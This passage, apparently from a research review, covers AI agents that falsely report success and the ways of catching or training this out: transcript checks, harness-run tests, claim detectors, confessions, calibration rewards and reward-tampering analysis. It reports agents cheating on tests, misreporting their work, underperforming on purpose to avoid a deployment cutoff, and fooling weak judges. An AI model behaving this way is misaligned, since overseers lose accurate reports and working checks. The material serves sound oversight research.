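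DeepSeek's statements of desire also explain little of its cheating. On a coding task with a faulty test, its reasoning often shifted toward cheating at a sentence such as "But wait, I want to pass". The researchers regenerated the reasoning without five such sentences. Cheating fell by about 5 percentage points on average, and the true effect could be zero. However, the replacement sentences often expressed a need for every test to pass, so some motivation to pass may have remained without the word "want".

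Calibration measures how far an agent's claims depart from the facts but doesn't explain why. If the cause is motivated reasoning, the error should grow when success becomes more valuable and the evidence stays the same, whereas a fixed cutoff predicts no change. In the same coding task, where an honest program passed five of the six tests, DeepSeek cheated more than ten times as often when that result earned no credit as when it earned five sixths of the credit. Xu and colleagues likewise found that rewards and threats greatly increased deception. Agents also seem drawn to finishing for its own sake, since DeepSeek and Gemini 3.5 Flash often kept working on the dashboard after a notice that the project would discard their changes. These experiments show that the stakes affect what agents do and report, but not that they affect what agents believe.

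Moving a cutoff also can't help a model that rates failures as highly as successes. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the best cutoff for their open decision models on phone screens, the models still scored only 59 to 63 percent, compared with 71 to 73 percent for a probe. The models' errors came from more than a bad cutoff, though they may have had nothing to do with motive. Self-attribution bias also makes a model worse at telling good patches from bad ones, which a uniform shift in its ratings would not do.

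One could define "motivated" without referring to wishes. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint toward one option, and called the reasoning motivated if the model chose that option only when it saw the hint. Probes used before the reasoning began predicted this about as well as a monitor model that read all of the reasoning, and probes used after it ended did better than the monitor. But a hint such as "an expert indicates the answer is A" is also evidence, so a model that follows it may be deferring sensibly. The roles in Kunda and Klein's trivia game were not evidence. An equivalent experiment for an agent would keep the agent's test results the same, change only what it gains from success, and measure its belief by something other than its report, such as its choice of reviewer.

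The term "motivated" is best reserved for errors that vary with the stakes. There is fairly good evidence of such errors in agents' reports, but little evidence of them in agents' beliefs. Developers need to distinguish motivated errors from other kinds because the repairs can differ. If an agent has the right evidence but applies a bad cutoff, developers can correct its verdicts afterward. If it stopped looking because it liked what it had found, someone has to collect the missing evidence.

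## Checking an agent's account against independent evidence

A reviewer who checks the work without relying on the agent's report can catch a false claim whatever caused it. Suppose 60 percent of the shop agent's fixes work, and a reviewer approves 90 percent of those. If the reviewer tests the website and approves only 30 percent of the fixes that don't work, an approved fix has an 82 percent chance of working. But if the reviewer reads only the agent's message, which is equally positive whether or not the fix works, the reviewer will approve good and bad fixes at the same rate, and an approved fix will still have a 60 percent chance of working.

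Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all depend on the same account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where several agents agreed that some work was finished, but all had inherited the account of the same failed attempt. Sion and April point out in *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) that an agent that misunderstands a specification will write code and tests that agree with each other and are both wrong. A second agent that reads the first one's code, tests or explanation may pick up the same misunderstanding.

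### Comparing claims with the database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success without relying on agents' accounts of the outcome. The larger of the paper's two datasets came from tau2-bench, in which a simulated customer asks an agent for help and a program then checks whether the system reached the right state. Of the 9,876 runs in that dataset, by models from eight families, 1,730 failed.

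Advani used text patterns to sort the failed runs by their last message. A message such as "your refund has been processed" counted as false success, and an admission of failure or a transfer to a human counted as honest failure. Messages that matched both patterns or neither were classed as ambiguous. A human check of 200 runs agreed with the sorting on 91.5 percent of them.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
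|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

These percentages are shares of failed runs. As a share of all runs, false success was about 10 percent in both airline and retail.

In the telecom tasks, the simulated user could check the result independently, which may explain why false success was so rare. But the comparison can't establish that this was the cause, because telecom was the only domain of this kind, had just 15 false successes, and involved fixing devices instead of changing orders or bookings. Some of the text patterns matched words like "refund" and "reservation", so they may have missed false claims about a repaired phone. A better experiment would give agents the same tasks with and without a user who can check. Even then, a drop in false success could mean either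 that agents had stopped lying or that users had corrected their sincere mistakes.

The rate also varied by model, from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found that Qwen tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. That resembles motivated reasoning, but the study did not vary what the model stood to gain.

The second dataset came from AppWorld, in which agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database, and a program separately checks the state of the apps. The agent had written "success" in 76 percent of the 1,879 failed runs Advani analysed. This figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder) were all more than two years old, and because it leaves out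 runs with no stated verdict and two agent designs that never reported failure.

### Model judges and confident wording

Many developers have a language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 300 tau2-bench runs. Sonnet had the best AUROC for telling false success from real success, 0.64, when it read transcripts without the agent's last message. Adding the benchmark's description of the correct actions didn't help.

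Confident wording misled the judges. They rated failure as much more likely when the agent admitted it than when the agent falsely claimed success, although the task had failed in both cases.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only the commands the agent had sent, and the best AUROC was 0.54. Advani attributes this to judges treating long, complex sequences of commands as a sign of completed work, even when the agent had only looked things up. But the score is hard to interpret because the test compared false successes with honest failures. A perfect judge would mark the task as failed in both groups and so score about 0.5.

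Simple classifiers trained on word counts from tau2-bench messages did better, reaching 0.83 on new tasks. If a company reviewed the most suspicious 10 percent of runs, the classifier would catch 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge, though half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. The classifier takes about a millisecond per run.

However, the classifiers transfer poorly between domains. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to 0.69 or lower. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised it to 0.83. A classifier learns the usual wording of false reports and doesn't check whether a refund exists, so it could miss false reports if agents learned to word them differently. On AppWorld, a classifier trained on sequences of commands reached 0.95, but it too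 only separated false successes from honest failures, which the verdict the agent wrote to the database already does.

A judge that reads only the conversation can still be useful. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), the model that performed each retail task then reviewed the last few messages, without access to the database. It rejected 61 percent of the wrong results and 17 percent of the correct ones, for less than a cent per run. Some of the wrong runs may have ended with the agent openly admitting failure, which would be easy to spot. The check also comes too late to reverse a refund or cancellation.

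### Judges that inspect the result

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called Sauron that can search both the transcript and the final state. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report, and the agent replies that the report is updated. Sauron finds an Amazon total of $1,147 in the saved report, but $1,832.48 in the account data the agent had retrieved.

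In Sauron, one model looks for evidence and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate component retrieves the source. If the claim gives an exact value, a program compares that value with the source. If the claim needs interpretation, another model checks it, seeing only the claim and the cited passage so that the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Sauron accepts a verdict only if confirmed claims support it.

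The researchers compared Sauron with other judges on 100 runs by an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. People had labelled each of the 2,586 requirements across these runs as met or unmet. All the judges used GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 score combines the share of a judge's flags that were correct with the share of unmet requirements it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Judge | What it can inspect besides the agent's response | F1 | Cost of 100 runs |
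|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $76 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 0.96 | $298 |

Most of the improvement came with access to the final state, but access alone isn't enough. In a second test, Sanayei and colleagues planted failures in some runs and matched each with a clean run. Sauron caught 97 percent of the failures and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the clean runs. Gandalf, when it also received the full transcript, caught 74 percent and wrongly flagged 7 percent. Where the agent's claims contradicted the final state, Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones.

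Sauron costs about $3 per run, hundreds of times as much as a quick reading of the last few messages. Someone also has to write down the requirements, about 26 per run in this test. Its results differed from the human labels in 65 cases, nearly always over what a requirement meant.

### Tests that the surrounding software runs

When a program can check the task, a model judge may not be necessary. The software that surrounds an agent, often called a harness, can run the tests itself. In the shop example, it would start the missing database, run the test suite on the saved code, and mark the task as done only if the tests ran and passed, regardless of what the agent wrote. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), most current agent frameworks instead treat the agent's report as the outcome.

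Running the tests independently catches failing code and false claims that the tests passed. This usually takes little effort, but someone has to write and maintain the tests. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness that runs tests only if the working folder contains a test file. The harness also has other checks, such as comparing the agent's summary with the files.

A harness also has to distinguish tests that pass from tests that never start. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes an agent that edited a Django function the test runner needed. Neither of the two requested test suites reached its tests, so a harness that only looks for failed tests would find none. The agent still claimed to have fixed the problem.

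Tests can also pass when the requested feature doesn't work. In another Django task, an agent had to repair the "flush" command, which sends waiting text to its destination immediately. The agent's patch flushed the text after every write but left the command broken. The official test wrote some text, called the command, and checked only that a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes after the write and called the command again, nothing happened.

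The checks may be faulty. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the tests of a benchmark for reviving old software. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The benchmark's developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that four automatic rules raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 30 to 42 percent. One rule was right all 161 times it intervened, but another was right only 5 percent of the time.

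Some harnesses only include an instruction for the agent to check its work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) has one that requires the agent to run whatever it changed before finishing, and to write "unverified" if it can't. Such instructions may lead to better checks, but the user still has to trust the agent's account of them.

### Tests that the agent writes

Having agents write more of their own tests seems to have little effect on their success rate. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of its runs and solved 72 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 98 percent and solved 63 percent.

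Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions. They asked two models to write new tests and told two others not to.

| Model | New instruction | Runs with new test files, before | Tasks solved, before | Tasks solved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 98% | 317 | 304 |
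| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88% | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes in the number of tasks solved was statistically significant. The amount of text the models read and wrote changed more. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 percent more text when it had to write tests, and Kimi read 49 percent less when it was not supposed to write tests.

The tests may still be useful. The true effect on Kimi could be a loss of up to 6 percentage points, and agents could still run a project's existing tests. The agents' test files also contained more statements that displayed values than checked them, so the agents may have written many of these files to explore the code. Chen and colleagues measured whether the code worked, not whether the agent described it accurately. An agent that has written and run a test might report more honestly even if its code is no better.

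### Checking a report claim by claim

A report usually contains claims that no test covers. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from SWE-chat, a collection also used by both Transluce and Tang and colleagues. They found that 37 percent of the reports had at least one claim that was false or went further than the record supported. That rate is much higher than Transluce's 2 percent for severe cases, mainly because they counted a report even if it had only a single wrong number.

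Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) it was supposed to update had not changed. Another agent reported that its new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had run on the previous version. Rerunning the tests or the health check would not have shown that either claim was false.

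Yang and colleagues built a detector that lists the checkable claims in an agent's report and compares each one with the transcript. It checks whether the agent described its observations accurately, whether the evidence concerns the right file or version, whether the work is as complete as the agent claimed, and whether the explanations are supported. It then returns a verdict on each claim with the relevant evidence.

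The detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When the researchers gave the same model the same records and only asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent, and 79 percent of its flags were correct. So how a reviewer uses the transcript matters, as well as whether it has one.

The detector can be too strict. In one case, an agent claimed that an installation had created a file, which the installer normally does, but the detector rejected the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterward. The detector also can't settle claims about events that the transcript doesn't record. And an agent that misunderstood the request could still pass if it accurately described what it did.

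Checking requires at least one more model to read a long transcript, but missed errors also take time to fix. In 286 cases where a user had challenged a false or unsupported claim, resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent activity.

High-stakes work may need a human reviewer, who can't easily read a whole transcript. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that turns the transcript into a map of evidence. A program first copies the agent's messages, commands and results. A model then groups them into steps and adds links that show which step produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim. The reviewer starts from a claim in the final report and follows the links back to the original records.

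In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and tested it. It then noticed that the function mishandled missing data, fixed it and ran a second test. The agent mentioned one passing test run in its final report, but the map showed which test had covered which behavior. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions and do not measure how many false claims it helps people catch. The model can also draw a wrong link, so reviewers still have to open the records.

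Comparing claims with transcripts also shows in which direction agents tend to err. In *AgentSWE* (2026), agents had to build or improve other agents and report on their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. This is consistent with a bias toward claiming success, but the numbers are small, and an admission of failure is probably harder to contradict than a claim of success.

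### Reviewing the work in a fresh session

A transcript contains the agent's arguments as well as the evidence, and those arguments can persuade a reviewer, as they persuaded Howe and Carroll's small monitor. One solution is to open a new conversation and give the reviewer the finished work without the agent's reasoning or summary. This also avoids self-attribution bias, because the work no longer appears to be the reviewer's own.

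In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 artifacts (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviews in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6 percent, compared with 21.7 percent for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1 percent, not significantly different from the fresh review. The method needs one extra session and no special software, but the fresh reviewer found only 27 percent of the errors. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs might help, though this gave mixed results in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments.

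A fresh reviewer may do better if it can run the work as well as read it. In Sion and April's method, the reviewer first writes tests from the specification and a list of the program's functions, without seeing the code, so the code can't influence what it expects. It then reads the code and adds tests for weak points. On three programs with 46 planted faults, a reviewer in a fresh session caught more faults than the author's own tests did. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally wrote a test that expected the wrong answer.

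The original programs were correct before the researchers planted the faults, so the author had not misread the specification or exaggerated its success. Its tests covered too little. The result is therefore evidence that a fresh reviewer tests more widely, but it doesn't show that the author's judgement was motivated.

In Sion and April's *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), a model from one company reviewed patches by a model from another, which might seem to make the review more independent. In 40 completed runs on 12 programming issues, the review never changed whether the patch passed the hidden tests. The model that wrote the patch decided how to respond, which may have weakened the reviews, since Greenblatt saw agents answer a reviewer's objections with invented time limits. But 12 issues are too few to show that such reviews are useless.

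## Rewarding accurate reports separately from success

Independent checks catch false claims after an agent makes them. Developers can also train agents by rewarding an accurate report of failure more than a false report of success. OpenAI tried the most direct version of this after its o3 model repeatedly misreported its own work.

### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

OpenAI's o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) attributes such deception partly to grading. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, even when its own reasoning shows doubt, because successful tricks earn high rewards. OpenAI offers this as an explanation but presents no experiment that traces o3's claims to particular graders. It also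 lists another possible source, the deceptive text that models learn from before reinforcement learning.

For GPT-5, OpenAI built tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not complete them. Some coding tasks lacked something essential, such as network access, or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return errors. It also removed parts of users' requests, such as the image in a question about an image.

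When developers design a task to be impossible, they know in advance that any claim of success is false. The grader can therefore catch nearly every false claim, so making one no longer raises the agent's expected reward.

| Test | What OpenAI measured | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
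| Questions about missing images | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Questions the model should decline | Questions it declined | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The fourth resembles them less and showed the smallest improvement. GPT-5 also differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remedy.

OpenAI also used a monitor to check the models' reasoning for deception in conversations representative of real use. It flagged about 4.8 percent of o3's responses and 2.1 percent of GPT-5's. On an internal test set, 81 percent of the monitor's flags were correct, and it found 84 percent of the deceptive conversations. But such a monitor is less likely to catch a model that has convinced itself of a false claim, so the drop is better evidence of less lying than of less self-deception.

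A later result from Smyth and colleagues looks much worse. The GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6 percent of incomplete file reviews. They falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of them and did not mention the gap in another 45.2 percent.

This does not prove that the remedy failed. Smyth and colleagues did not test o3, or a copy of GPT-5.6 trained without impossible tasks, so we don't know what the rate would have been without the remedy. OpenAI may also have changed its training in other ways since GPT-5. And the 93.6 percent covers only incomplete reviews, so it would leave out any reviews that the models finished because of the training and would otherwise have cut short and misreported.

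A model that learns to report obstacles may not learn to report that it chose to stop. A more direct remedy would be to train agents on long, tedious tasks that they can finish, and reward them when their reports match the record of what they did.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that a narrow correction will be enough, because the pressure to appear finished exists throughout post-training. OpenAI has also found new kinds of deception since GPT-5. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card repeats the earlier tests and adds two behaviors it had seen in GPT-5.1, including asking for unnecessary confirmations.

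### When training ignores the report

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that already admits its failures will keep doing so if further training does not score its reports. The task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first used examples to teach a small Qwen model to say when its answer had failed. They then trained it by reinforcement learning that scored only the answer, and repeated this training 20 times.

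The 20 models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. In some of the remaining failures, the model stopped without comment, and in others it presented a wrong answer as correct.

On average, the trained models admitted 63 percent of their failures, compared with 68 percent for the starting model, and half of them admitted more than it did. So this training did not consistently push models toward false claims. Admissions and false claims earned the same reward, and the admission rate drifted. In another set of runs, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer divided up its calculations, which slightly altered the rounding. This change alone produced admission rates ranging from 19 to 85 percent.

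The drift also occurs in behavior unrelated to failure. When nothing in the prompts indicated whether a model should write "Thanks for the question", the phrase appeared in anywhere from 0 to 90 percent of responses. But 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly at the end of training when a marker in the prompt indicated whether to write it.

These results make comparisons between single models harder to interpret. Two runs of the same procedure could differ by more than o3 and GPT-5 did on the coding test. But the main model in these experiments was tiny, and OpenAI's models went through much more varied training. Larger models also varied widely, but their success rates varied more too.

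Feng and colleagues reduced the drift by penalizing a model for moving away from its starting behavior on failed answers. Admission rates became much more consistent. The smallest models solved fewer puzzles as a result, while a larger one solved slightly more. The penalty can only preserve honest reporting, so the starting model must already report honestly.

### Confessions

OpenAI's "confessions" method, from a paper by Manas Joglekar and colleagues, rewards honesty directly and keeps that reward apart from the reward for the task. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes it, the method has five steps:

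1. The model does the task and answers the user as usual.
2. A system message then asks it for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and goal, stated or implied, that the answer should have met. It judges whether the answer met each one and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the judgements are accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
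5. Training applies this score only to the confession. The answer keeps its own reward, even if the confession reveals that the model cheated to get it.

The shop's agent could therefore earn one reward for claiming that all tests pass and another for confessing that none ran. Barak, Wu and colleagues (*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

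The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues explain why they don't expect a model to learn to fool it. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so it learns to cheat. If the confession judge is equally easy to fool, denying the cheating will also work half the time. But a model that cheated can confess by pointing to the line of code where it did so, and a judge can check one line much more easily than it can search a whole program for faults. If a true confession convinces the judge more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average for confessing than for denying.

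OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks meant to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where it behaved well. If a model misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, a 4.4 percent rate would mean it failed to confess in more than a fifth of those cases.

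In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both the answer and the confession. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its length, and the judge increasingly accepted wrong answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. This supports the argument that telling the truth is easier than maintaining a lie. But a model might also admit such a trick without confession training, as Ghosh's cheating agents did when asked for a final report. To measure the effect of the training, researchers would need to compare the model with one that had learned the same trick without it.

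Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to say that this had made it fail an objective, and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. The model may have become more honest, or it may only have learned to examine its work more thoroughly. Either would make the confessions more useful, but only the first would mean that the training had corrected a tendency to lie.

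### What a model might not confess

When the model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. OpenAI calls this "genuine confusion". But an agent that had talked itself out of noticing a problem would also seem confused, so this category could include self-deception as well as honest error. Confessions therefore work better against lying than against sincere false beliefs.

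The method could still help a self-deceived agent, because it rewards the agent for rechecking the evidence. To show that the shop's tests had passed, the agent would have to look for their output, and it would find the error message instead. Its claim to have fixed the double charge would be harder to correct, because the agent could cite the two changed lines as evidence and repeat its mistake in the confession. The confession would correct that mistake only if the agent noticed that it had never checked the fix, or if the judge had caught unchecked fixes often enough in training to teach the agent to look for them.

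A confession also takes place in the same conversation as the work, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient toward their own patches in that setting. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a confessing model can draw on its earlier activations, which an outside monitor of its reasoning can't access. They had not yet tested whether models confess more accurately about their own work than about another model's.

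A more direct test would be to ask for a confession when a model has written down a doubt in its reasoning and then explained it away, as DeepSeek did with its estimate of 149 milliseconds. A confession that mentioned the doubt would show that the model could still retrieve it. If the model repeated the excuse instead, training on honesty alone might not be enough.

A model's confession can also leave out its motive. In one test, OpenAI tells the model that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 percent, which may lead it to give wrong answers on purpose. Confessions on this test seemed to get worse with training. When Barak and colleagues read the failed confessions, they found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold.

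The chain of thought may be a better place to look for such influences. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either a model's reasoning or its confession and tested, among other things, whether the monitor could tell if a hint or a bias had affected an answer. The monitor often did worse with the confession, though confessions sometimes helped. Confessions also follow a fixed format, so a model might answer every question honestly without mentioning a problem the questions don't cover.

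Confession training could also, in theory, make the model worse at its ordinary tasks, because it changes the same weights the model uses for them (*Split Personality Training*, 2026). The paper's method instead trains a small set of additional weights to give honest reports, and switches them off while the model is working.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A calibration reward scores the agent's stated chance of success instead of a written account. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start from the fact that ordinary training gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model was sure of it or guessed. Overconfidence therefore costs nothing. They have the model state a probability q that its answer is correct, and set the reward to

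s − (q − s)²,

where s is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error for forecasts.

If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero when q = p and otherwise reduces the reward, so the best policy is to state the true probability. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model still benefits from getting better at the task. If the shop agent's fix has a 60 percent chance of working, its average reward is 0.36 if it says 60 percent and 0.20 if it says 100 percent. If it raises the chance to 80 percent and reports that, its average reward is 0.64.

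The balance between the two terms matters. If the error term has weight w, an agent that states its true chance earns an average of

p − wp(1 − p).

When w is greater than 1, a weak agent can gain by failing predictably. With w = 2 and a 30 percent chance of success, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, reported with zero confidence, earns 0. Any agent whose chance of success is below 1 − 1/w has this incentive.

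Damani and colleagues proved that other scoring rules also reward both accuracy and calibration, as long as their penalties are bounded and the reward for a correct answer is large enough. The common logarithmic score has unbounded penalties, so a sufficiently weak agent can always gain by failing on purpose. They confirmed this with a guessing game in which the model could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. A model trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so it was perfectly calibrated but never correct. A model trained with the squared error kept guessing and was right 34 percent of the time.

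In their main experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence.

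| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same, plus 0.5 for declining to answer | 62% | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| Calibration reward only, whole response | 0% | 0.00 | n/a | 0.00 |
| Calibration reward only, confidence part | 62% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
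| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Adding the calibration term barely reduced accuracy and greatly improved calibration on subjects outside the training data, where ordinary training had made calibration worse. Telling the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered much more than the instruction.

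The two calibration-only versions started from a model already trained to answer correctly. When the reward covered the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When the reward covered only the confidence part, much as a confession reward covers only the confession, the model stayed accurate. But its AUROC was just 0.53, so it had learned roughly how often it was right but not which answers were right. Damani and colleagues suggest that training on accuracy and calibration together may help a model learn which answers are right, though the confidence-only version may also have done poorly because of the model it started from.

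### Calibration in agents

Damani and colleagues tested only question answering, mathematics and the guessing game, so their results don't show that the method works for agents on long tasks. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *The Confidence Dichotomy* by training small models to answer questions with a search tool. In a preliminary test, learning to search had made a model more confident in its wrong answers, raising its average confidence from 0.88 to 0.95 on one set of questions. Learning to run code for mathematics problems had the opposite effect, probably because a failed program gives clear feedback.

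They also noticed a weakness in the reward when w = 1. With zero stated confidence, a correct answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one. And an agent that raises its chance of success from 0 to 10 percent gains only 0.01 on average, so it has little reason to try. With w = 1/3, it gains 0.07. Xuan and colleagues tried this weight and a new formula that always gives a correct answer at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0. If the formula's two calibration terms have equal weight, it is equivalent to the original reward with a w below 1. If the weights differ, the agent can earn more by misstating its chance of success. For example, if the penalty on wrong answers were doubled, an agent with a 60 percent chance would earn the most by reporting 43 percent.

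The new formula kept accuracy competitive, and calibration rewards reduced calibration error by up to 68 percent. The improvement carried over from a local copy of Wikipedia to live web search. These agents used tools over several steps, but only to answer short factual questions.

Hathidara came closest to studying long tasks, because an attempt in its three simulated environments can take dozens of actions. The model stated its chance of success at each step, and the reward compared that estimate with the final outcome. Training a small Qwen model this way as it played the household game cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering its success rate.

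But the model mostly learned which tasks it tended to fail. It was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which an agent must do to report accurately on its own work. In two of the three environments, the number of steps and the length of the output in recorded runs predicted success about as well as the trained model's confidence, or better. These tasks are also far shorter and simpler than the coding work on which current agents overclaim.

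A calibrated confidence estimate doesn't guarantee an honest message. An agent could learn to put its chance of success at 30 percent and still write that all tests pass, unless training also scores the message for accuracy.

Calibration rewards also depend on a grader that correctly judges whether the agent succeeded. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and the grader accepts all of the successes and 40 percent of the failures. The grader will record success 70 percent of the time, so the agent will earn the most by stating 70 percent, even if it correctly estimates its success rate at 50 percent. The games and quizzes in these experiments had clear right answers, so this problem hardly arose. On the hard-to-check tasks that Greenblatt blames for apparent-success-seeking, a calibration reward would teach the agent to predict the grader's verdict, including its mistakes.

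## Designs that separate the judging part from the acting part

Confessions and calibration rewards score a model's judgement separately from its work, but the same weights still produce both. Some researchers would split the two jobs between a part of the system that acts and a part that estimates whether the work succeeded. They would train the second part only for the accuracy of its estimates.

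The judging and acting parts can't be fully independent, because the acting part has to use the judging part's estimates, and much of the judging part's evidence comes from the acting part's work. If the acting part gains from a high estimate, it can get one by doing the task well or by tampering with that evidence.

### Parts that work against each other

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate the danger with a deliberately crude design. An epistemic subsystem aims only for accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem uses those beliefs to track its progress. If the instrumental subsystem is much more capable than the epistemic one, it may try to deceive it. In the shop example, the instrumental subsystem might run only tests it expected to pass, and the epistemic subsystem would then draw a reasonable conclusion from one-sided evidence.

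Demski and Garrabrant say it isn't realistic to treat subsystems as separate agents with their own goals. But they argue that a safe design should be robust to relative scale, meaning it should not depend on its parts being about equally capable. Howe and Carroll's small monitor lacked this robustness, because the monitored model's reasoning could persuade it.

They also ask how a system can get one of its parts to do a task rather than convince the other parts that it is doing it. They generally advise avoiding parts with conflicting goals, which counts against simply adding a judge and training the agent to satisfy it.

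An idea from Daniel Dewey aims to remove an agent's reason to hack its judge. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a website, and a box issues its rewards. If the agent wants a high output from the box, it has a reason to hack it. But if the agent runs the predicted outcome of each plan through the box as it is now, the plan to hack the box gets a low score, because hacking it would not fix the website.

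### Which objectives give a reason to tamper

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, used causal influence diagrams to work out which objectives give an agent no reason to tamper with its reward. A diagram shows the agent's decisions, its rewards and the relevant facts about the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Without such a path the agent has no reason to tamper, though it may also have none when a path exists.

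If the shop's agent earns a reward when the test output shows a pass, there are at least two paths:

agent's edits → website charges correctly → test output → reward

agent's edits → test script → test output → reward

The owner wants the agent to repair the website, but rewriting the test script would earn the same reward.

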